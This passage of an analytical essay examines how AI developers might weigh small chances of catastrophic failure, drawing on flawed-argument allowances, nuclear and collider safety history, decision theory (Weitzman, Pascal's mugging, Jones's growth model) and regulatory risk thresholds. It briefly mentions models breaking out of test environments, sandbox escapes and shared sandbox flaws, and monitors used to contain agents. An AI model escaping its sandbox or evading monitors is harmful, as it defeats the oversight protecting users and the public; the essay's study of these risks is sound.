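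Software engineers met this problem when they had several teams write the same program and took a majority vote on the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how programmers with similar training tended to misread a specification in the same way, although the extra versions could still make the system more reliable. Similarly, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that three AI-written versions gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

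Training methods may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, and concluded that the techniques easiest to add to current training share almost all of their failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical and depends on their own judgement, so it is better evidence of where to look for shared weaknesses than of how large the overlap is.

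Safeguards that don't use language models can still fail together if they share infrastructure. OpenAI's sandboxes all relied on the same service for installing software, so one flaw in that service could undermine every sandbox.

Testing can also disable several safeguards together, because developers may switch them off at once, as OpenAI and Anthropic both had. The combined miss rate of the full set of safeguards is then irrelevant, and safety depends entirely on containment. Sakharov describes how an accelerator's control system withdraws permission to run the beam if it cannot confirm that a required safeguard is working. An AI developer could similarly have its software block a hacking test until it has confirmed that the network is isolated and a monitor is running.

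### When the argument itself is flawed

A developer who multiplies the miss rates of dependent safeguards has made a mistake in the risk calculation itself, and better measurements of each safeguard won't correct it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any calculated risk is only the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

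P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is right. The reader needs P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, which also accounts for the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and puts the risk at one in a thousand if it is. The total is

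10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but when the calculated risk is almost zero, there is far more room above it than below.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on getting them right. Besides calculation errors, the model may leave out something important, or the underlying theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody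 yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the total risk depends heavily on it. If the reader in the example had put it at one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, almost the same as the report's figure. At one in ten, the total would be one in ten thousand. Many flaws leave the conclusion intact, so a high error rate among published arguments does not by itself mean a high risk. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea how large this risk is. Their formula is most useful for working out how low it would have to be for a project to be acceptable, and then asking whether anyone has reason to believe it is that low.

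For AI, the allowance for error can matter even with ordinary numbers. Some developers support a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case arguing that a model could not give attackers useful help with hacking. The argument had seven components. If the components are independent and the argument needs all of them, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

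A developer might estimate the risk of a severe failure at one in ten thousand and be 95% confident in the argument behind that estimate. If the argument is wrong, the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about six in ten thousand, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Further tests that lower the original estimate would barely change the overall risk, but a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions could lower it a lot.

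### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether an explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air and oceans and destroy the world. Writers often report that the physicists put the chance at three in a million, but the origin of that number is doubtful.

It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton thought the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million, a limit that the scientists' estimate "allegedly" met. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead reports from the same interview that Compton had calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million, which is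 about a ninth as large and is a result rather than a limit. In 1975 H. C. Dudley revived the story and gave three in a million as the probability itself. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the reply of the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question during the war: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

The wartime calculations seem to support Bethe. PJ Media (2025) quotes the science writer Philip Ball's account that Edward Teller and two colleagues found no danger even when they assumed generously high temperatures. It also quotes David Hawkins, who wrote in a 1947 history that the reaction would lose more energy than it produced at any temperature, "by a reasonable factor". The three-in-a-million figure is therefore best treated as a limit that Compton may have set, known only from an interview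 14 years after the first test. It is not good evidence that anyone calculated such a risk.

Ord and colleagues are right that an argument that something is impossible shows only that it is impossible if the argument is sound, but the margin Hawkins describes also matters. If the energy losses were several times the gains, a modest mistake would not have made the bomb dangerous, so the risk given a flaw was lower than it would have been with a narrow margin. The fact that the atmosphere did not ignite is little evidence either way, because it almost certainly would not have ignited even if the risk had been three in a million.

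### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to the designers' model. The Los Alamos team understood the theory but left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb.

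This shows that leading experts can get an important physical prediction wrong by a factor of two to four even when they know that lives are at stake. Protecting against the error would have required a safety margin at least that large. But Ord and colleagues chose this case because the prediction was wrong. To estimate how often such arguments fail, we would also need to count the weapons tests whose yields matched predictions.

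### The collider reviews

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

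In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this using the ages of planets, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues rightly present this as proof that serious safety arguments contain errors that experts overlook. But the new limit was lower than the old one, so the case also shows that a safety argument can be flawed and still reach the right conclusion.

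The main fear about the LHC was that it would create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Physicists never published a probability, although *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No one could justify that much confidence in any argument. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the total risk would be 10⁻²⁴, far above 10⁻⁴⁰.

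The published review by Mangano and Steven Giddings was stronger than one would expect from that number, because it made three successive arguments for safety. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced any that were dangerous. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure but do not think it settles the matter. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the probability) and the review has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for assuming that it was.

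This criticism seems too harsh on the review. The evidence from surviving stars doesn't depend on whether black holes evaporate, so a disaster would require several separate arguments to be wrong in the dangerous direction. The arguments are not fully independent, though, because the same two people wrote them all and could have made the same mistake in each.

CERN also underestimated a more ordinary hazard. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov notes that the flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier safety analysis. Because the accident was survivable, CERN was able to revise the scenario and its protective measures afterward.

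### Whether an allowance for error would block everything

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for unknown flaws in every safety argument need not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil has zero chance of destroying the world by some unknown mechanism. But without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

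A related objection, Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, a person can forbid almost anything by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) calls this a reasonable point and thinks that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He considers the objection irrelevant to AI for now, because the probabilities of disaster that people have claimed for AI are far from tiny. That may be true of AI as a whole, but a developer who claims a tiny risk for one release still has to defend the claim.

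The objection defeats a standard allowance added to every activity. A fixed one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be the same for a pencil as for a collider, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The objection is much weaker when people can name a mechanism that makes one option more dangerous than another. For AI agents, some of those mechanisms have already operated on a small scale, for example when models broke out of a test environment. But holding a model back can also do harm, for instance by slowing medical research or sending users to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and estimates of those harms may be wrong too. A developer who allows for error only when estimating the harms of release, or only when estimating the harms of delay, will get a biased answer.

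The allowance can also shrink as people check the argument. Ord and colleagues recommend having others reproduce the calculations, assigning a team to argue that the danger is real, and testing what the argument implies about smaller, more common accidents. If a developer's safety case implies one minor sandbox escape per million runs but the developer has recorded fifty, the argument contains an error, and its much lower figure for severe failures is also unreliable.

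## Rules for weighing a small chance of a very large loss

A developer with an estimate of the risk, including an allowance for error, still needs a rule for acting on it. The usual starting point is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If a release brings a benefit *B* and has a chance *p* of causing a loss *L*, the developer should go ahead only if

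*B* > *p* × *L*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the break-even probability, *B*/*L*. If the benefit is $10 billion and the possible loss is $10 trillion, the break-even probability is one in a thousand. A release with an overall risk of six in ten thousand, as in the safety-case example above, would pass because its expected loss is $6 billion, $4 billion less than the benefit.

A company's break-even probability may differ from society's. Suppose the company can lose at most $1 trillion before it goes bankrupt, so that other people bear the remaining $9 trillion. If it keeps the whole $10 billion benefit, its break-even probability is one in a hundred, ten times the limit for society. At a risk of one in 200, the company's expected gain is $5 billion, while society's expected loss is $40 billion. In practice, customers get much of the benefit. If the company kept only $1 billion of it,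 its limit would be one in a thousand, the same as society's. So the company is too willing to take risks only if other people bear a larger share of the loss than they receive of the benefit.

### How risk builds up over releases

Suppose the company releases 20 models, each with a 1% chance of a severe failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If five companies each did this, their combined chance would be about 63%. To keep its total for 20 releases at 1%, a company would have to hold the chance for each release to about one in 2,000.

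The accumulation of risk over many releases is not by itself a reason to reject expected value. If each release has a greater expected benefit than expected loss, so do all 20 together. But a severe enough failure would also destroy the benefits of earlier releases and prevent those of later ones, and a developer who considers one release at a time can easily leave these losses out of *L*.

### Risk aversion and the value of waiting

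Expected value treats a loss of $10 trillion as exactly a thousand times as bad as a loss of $10 billion. Most economists instead assume that each extra dollar matters more to people who have less, so very large losses are disproportionately bad. They therefore maximise expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome matters to people. A common choice is

*U*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

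where *c* is consumption and γ measures risk aversion. When γ is 2, a small gain has to be weighed against a loss that counts for more than its dollar value. Losing a tenth of consumption lowers the break-even probability by only a tenth, but losing half of it halves the break-even probability, and losing 90% cuts it to a tenth. Risk aversion therefore changes little for a $10 trillion loss spread evenly over the world economy, since that is less than a tenth of a year's output. It matters a great deal if the loss ruins some people completely or threatens civilisation.

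Some philosophers would let people give bad outcomes extra weight even after this adjustment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with probabilities too imprecise to state as single numbers.

Irreversibility is another reason for caution, because a developer can release a model later but can't undo a catastrophe. Suppose a year's delay would cost $1 billion of the benefit from the release with a $10 billion benefit and a $6 billion expected loss. Releasing now is worth $4 billion. If research during that year were certain to reveal any dangerous flaw, waiting would be worth about $9 billion. If the research had only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, waiting would be worth $3.6 billion, so the developer should release now. The two options are equal when the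 chance is one in six.

This is still an expected value calculation, but it compares releasing now with releasing later, rather than with never releasing. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) cites a similar result by Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its harms are partly irreversible. But the value of waiting depends on learning something. Another year of ordinary testing would reveal little about a failure rate of one in a hundred billion queries, so a developer that wants to justify a delay should be able to name the research that would change its mind.

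### Precaution and fat-tailed losses

The precautionary principle goes further. In its moderate form, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against a serious or irreversible threat. In its strict form, anyone who wants to take a potentially catastrophic action must first show that it is safe. The best argument for the strict form is that the people who profit from an action usually also supply the risk estimates, so the burden of proof should fall on them. But no developer can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so the strict form would forbid every release. It would also forbid many delays, because holding back a medical technology can lead to deaths.

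In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) derived a "generalized precautionary principle" from expected utility. His result concerns fat tails, meaning probabilities that fall slowly as losses get larger. Suppose a $10 billion loss has a one in 100 chance, and each tenfold larger loss is five times rarer. The $10 billion loss adds $100 million to the expected loss, the $100 billion loss adds $200 million, and the $1 trillion loss adds $400 million, so the total depends almost entirely on the largest loss the analyst includes. If each tenfold larger loss were 20 times rarer, the contributions would halve at each step and never add up to more than $200 million.

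Weitzman argues that people who learn about a danger from limited data should expect fat tails. Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption, so that a disaster is a very negative *y*. If people knew how widely *y* could vary, they could use a bell curve, on which extreme values are so rare that they hardly matter. But they have to estimate the spread from *n* observations plus some prior knowledge, whose strength he calls *k*, and the true spread may be larger than their estimate. When they average over the possible spreads, the probability of an extreme value falls only like

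|*y*|^−(*n* + *k*)

Meanwhile, the value of one more unit of consumption rises exponentially as *y* falls, because people in a ruined world would need it so badly. However large *n* is, this rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability. So people should be willing to give up an infinite amount today to secure one more unit of future consumption. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

He avoids concluding that society should pay an infinite price by assuming that survival has a finite value, which sets a minimum level of consumption. If γ is 2 and people value survival at 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on how much civilisation is worth, which nobody knows. An analyst who ignores the worst cases as too speculative may therefore leave out the most important part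 of the calculation.

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If the probability density of very low consumption falls like *c*ᵏ as *c* approaches zero (this *k* is not Weitzman's), expected utility is finite whenever

γ < *k* + 2

With γ at 2.5 and *k* at 1.5, for example, the tail is fat but expected utility is finite. The utility function also has an absurd consequence. Under Weitzman's assumptions, before he adds the floor, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

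Nordhaus's most useful contribution for a developer is a test of whether the tail matters to a decision. Suppose a city bases its building code only on earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, and so keeps houses 100 metres from a fault. It then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and lower. If the required distance stops growing, the city can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, no cut-off is safe. Nordhaus also notes that Weitzman's theorem does not include policies. If nothing could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, they would be irrelevant to a decision about asteroid defences.

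Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among threats that might be comparable to climate change, though in 2009 he thought climate change was more worrying. He was less worried about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. Nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI, so by his criterion it now looks more like climate change than like asteroids. A highly capable agent with internet access has no obvious limit on the damage it can do, but a model that can only sort a company's invoices does have one, and its developer can ignore the tail beyond that limit.

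### Pascal's mugging and the case for a cut-off

Taking huge but unlikely losses seriously raises the problem of Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger offers Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, delivered by magic, in exchange for his wallet. Pascal gives the mugger only a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of keeping his word, but the offer is still worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet. However low the probability, a big enough promise would make up for it. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* describes a version in which the mugger threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people unless he is given five dollars.

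The simplest defence is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero, regardless of the stakes. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who always maximise expected utility will in some situations almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no gain. The research organisation Rethink Priorities defends a cut-off in *An epistemic defense of rounding down* on the grounds that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish a very small probability from zero. That is true, but evidence that coarse may also fail to rule out a much larger probability.

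A probability cut-off has to apply to some unit, such as a query or a year, and the choice of unit can decide whether a risk is ignored. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that an existential risk of one in 100 per century is also one in 5.2 billion per minute. With a cut-off of one in a million, the earlier developer with a billion queries a year and a 1% yearly risk would ignore the risk on each query but count it over the year. Applying the cut-off to the whole period of a decision helps, but 20 releases whose risks each fall just below it may together exceed it.

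Cut-offs can also lead to inconsistent choices. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either still lets tiny chances dominate decisions or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Some philosophers therefore accept that tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes can dominate a decision, a view known as fanaticism. For any guaranteed good outcome and any probability above zero, it holds that a gamble with that probability of some much better outcome is preferable. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states the version for losses, in which a tiny chance of an extreme disaster can be worse than any given bad outcome. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, admits that this seems absurd but points out that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities.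 In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a man with one year to live. The devil offers him a 99.9% chance of ten years, with immediate death otherwise, and he accepts. The devil then repeatedly offers him ten times as many years in exchange for another 0.1% cut in his chance of survival. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. To avoid this, he must either refuse at some point to give up a tiny bit of probability for a vastly greater reward, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

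But fanaticism has problems too. In one game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The game's expected value is infinite, though every actual prize is finite. So after playing, a fanatic would pay $100 to swap any prize for a fresh game. Knowing this beforehand, the fanatic would pay $50 to be barred from swapping, even though keeping the prize is free. Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive. A popular compromise is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, but a very high limit can still give fanatical results.

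Most deployment decisions don't depend on settling this. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which is serious without any exotic theory. The problem returns when people count future generations. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger gives Pascal published estimates of how long the Earth could support human life, instead of claiming magical powers. With enough future people at stake, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk could outweigh almost any present benefit.

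Hiller and Hasan argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that a tiny chance of a great reward can be discounted when many equally unlikely possibilities balance it, such as a second mugger who would punish payment. Ord and colleagues give much the same answer to the worry about dropping a pencil. Both answers work only against arbitrary claims, not against a danger with a known mechanism.

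### Economic growth against extinction

Most of these theories take *B* and *L* as given. Jones tries to work them out for AI as a whole. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He calls these risk figures "completely made up", and uses them to see how the answer changes with the assumptions. Society should keep using AI until

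value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the left side, the ratio of the two, is about 6. The right side is 10. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to their consumption, so society should use AI until the left side reaches 10, then stop.

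How long society should use AI depends on risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly with wealth, and society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use AI at all.

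In a second model, the extinction risk occurs only once, at the start, and successful AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
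| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify far more risk, because Jones measures them in the same units as extinction. For any one person, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as dangerous as the certain death of a random tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the limits on acceptable risk. Giving more weight to the future lowers these limits toward zero if AI brings only wealth, but raises them above 90% in one example where AI also extends lives.

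These limits are far higher than one in a thousand because they compare having advanced AI with never having it. A developer usually decides whether to release one model now or somewhat later. On Jones's assumptions about mortality, delaying the whole technology by a year would lead to the deaths of about 0.5% of the population, or 40 million people. Ignoring economic growth, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. If a single release brought the technology forward by one day, it would save about 110,000 lives, which would justify an extra extinction risk of only about one in 73,000. The deaths caused by delay are a serious argument for earlier release, but they don't justify accepting a 29% or even a 1% risk of extinction on an individual release.

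### The claim that a rival will release anyway

Companies can also argue that holding a model back achieves nothing because a competitor will release something similar. They are right that risk should be measured against what would happen otherwise. If attackers can already get the same help from another company's model, a new release adds little to the risk of misuse.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. If two companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of a severe failure, the total risk is about 2%, and either company could halve it by holding back. A rival's release also reduces the benefit of the company's own release. If the rival would supply 90% of the benefit and cause 90% of the harm anyway, *B* and *L* both fall to a tenth of their original values, so the break-even probability stays the same.

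A better version of the argument is that the company's model is safer than the rival's and would draw users away from it. That can be a good reason to release, but every company can believe its own model is safer, and each release pressures the others to hurry. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, describes leading companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

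Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should slow down. OpenAI's decision that same month to hold back a powerful model without waiting for its competitors to agree is some evidence for his view. But OpenAI also launched other models that month, so the decision shows only that a company can delay one release. It doesn't show that a company could bear the consequences of dropping out of the competition.

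### Safety measures that postpone failure

All these rules assume that better safeguards reduce the expected loss. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, challenge this assumption with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

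Their argument about AI has four premises. A safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly happen. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be. Safety measures mean that AI is more powerful when it first fails. And people shouldn't do things they expect to make matters worse. It follows that people shouldn't adopt such safety measures.

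One reply is that safeguards may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to reach, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Another reply is that developers can limit the harm of a failure instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this could stop a final catastrophe, because damage is usually harder to undo than to cause. But they concede that, in the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber up and slow her fall, and could be a good idea. Sandboxes and strict permission systems are more like these handles than like chalk.

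The most doubtful premise is that failure is certain. If a safeguard cut the chance of ever having a catastrophe from 100% to 50% but doubled the damage if one occurred, the expected loss would stay the same. Any larger cut would make the safeguard worthwhile. Learning also matters more than Cappelen and colleagues allow. They reply that their reasoning applies again after each failure, but that ignores the possibility that one failure makes the next less likely. People can also learn from small incidents without giving up the safeguards that prevent large failures. The intrusions of July 2026 killed nobody, so they don't count as failures on this definition, yet both companies added monitors and tests as a result.

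The argument does identify a mistake a developer could make. Suppose new safeguards cut the chance of a severe failure to a tenth of what it was, and the developer uses them to justify releasing a model that could do 20 times as much damage. The expected loss then doubles. A developer should therefore judge a safeguard together with the releases it makes possible.

### Who bears the risk

Expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. This is easier to defend when the same people get both, or when the winners can compensate the losers. A severe AI failure could harm people who have never used the product, and nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post. Investors can decline to buy the shares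 if they dislike that risk, but everyone else on Earth would bear it without being able to refuse.

Even perfectly informed people would disagree about how much risk to accept. In Jones's model, poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they would take larger gambles than rich people. A single limit for the whole world would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. A company in a rich country can't assume it knows which group's preferences it represents.

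Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since any one person could veto a vaccine or an airline. People accept many small imposed risks, usually because a public authority has set limits that apply to everyone. Industrial regulators often set stricter limits for the public than for workers, who have at least some choice. Consent through a government is imperfect, especially for people in other countries, but it is better than leaving the decision to the company that profits from the risk.

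### Whether the probability is really small

The chance of disaster has so far been assumed to be small, but some people who build AI think it is large. The Jerusalem Post reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high". Cappelen and colleagues cite a survey in which 36% of AI researchers agreed, at least weakly, that AI could cause a disaster as bad as a full-scale nuclear war this century.

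Figures like Nanda's are personal judgements, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Each person has to judge whether AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone, whether it will have goals that lead to this or help someone who wants it, and whether people will fail to stop it. Reasonable people can differ by a factor of ten at each step. The survey question is also much weaker evidence than it sounds, because respondents can agree that something could happen and still think it very unlikely.

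Such figures call for caution for other reasons too. Nanda spoke in a project by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, that collected testimonials from people worried about the technology. Researchers who think the danger is slight had little reason to take part. Some people suspect that talk of extinction is meant to advertise the products' power, though the employees in the project insist that their fears are sincere. Someone who works on these systems may know a lot about how they fail but little about how societies respond to disasters.

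These objections make the 10% figure unreliable, but they don't show that the true figure is tiny. ABC7 Los Angeles asked how reasonable fears of a catastrophe were and answered that no one knows. A developer who gives Nanda's estimate only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise assumes no risk, still arrives at a 1% chance of extinction.

That figure covers AI as a whole. Spread evenly over 100 major releases, it comes to about one in ten thousand for each. If the only possible loss were $10 trillion, a release with a $10 billion benefit would easily pass the expected value test. But at $10 million per life, a typical American figure, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80,000 trillion. If the possible loss is extinction, the same release passes only if the chance of extinction is below one in eight million. With a chance of one in ten thousand, it would need a benefit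 of $8 trillion to break even.

A single release might justify that only if it were essential to the kind of growth and medical progress in Jones's model. For AI as a whole, Nanda's 10% exceeds Jones's limits for more cautious societies if AI brings only fast growth (1.9% and 4.9%), but not if it also halves the death rate (26.5% and 29%). Someone who accepts both Nanda's estimate and Jones's model would therefore need to be fairly confident that AI will greatly extend lives before agreeing to the gamble, and would still have reason to wait if waiting could improve the odds.

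## Numerical limits on acceptable risk

A developer that calculates its own break-even probability must put a value on other people's losses, and it usually does so after building the product. Other dangerous industries use a risk acceptance criterion, a rule stated in advance for how much risk is tolerable. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* reports that a government agency commonly sets the tolerable level in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine.

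### Aviation, reactors and the British bands

The best-known limit comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants catastrophic failures, which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, to happen less than once per billion flight hours. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online survey of such limits, gives a looser range for minor failures, from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 per flight hour, with two more bands between minor and catastrophic.

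Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then guessed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. The limit therefore applies to each type of fault, not to crashes in general.

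Because testing can't confirm a rate this low, engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination would fail together. For software, the FAA asks for a more rigorous development process where a fault could do more harm, and it doesn't ask for a failure probability. Language models are also software, and nobody can divide one into parts with known failure rates, so developers can't calculate a model's failure rate this way even if they adopt the same numerical limit.

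The NRC holds that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death or fatal cancer that people nearby already face. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, a plant may add a risk of one in two million a year. This is hard to check directly, so the NRC also limits the chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt, to one in 10,000 per reactor per year. That limit is much looser because a damaged core usually kills nobody if the containment building holds.

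The record of the world's reactors can be roughly compared with the NRC's limit only because they have run for a long time and some have melted down. At least five power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is two and a half times the limit. However, most of the world's reactors never had to meet that limit, and three of the five meltdowns happened at Fukushima after a single tsunami.

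British regulators use two limits on risk. For nuclear plants, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and may stop only when the next safety measure would cost "grossly" more than it is worth.

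Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by it. Over 40 years, the plant would kill four people on average. A £10 million filter would halve that number, at a cost of £5 million per life saved. If the government values a life at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter. Under ALARP, the operator might still have to install it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate. Critics complain that the standard is vague and discourages innovation.

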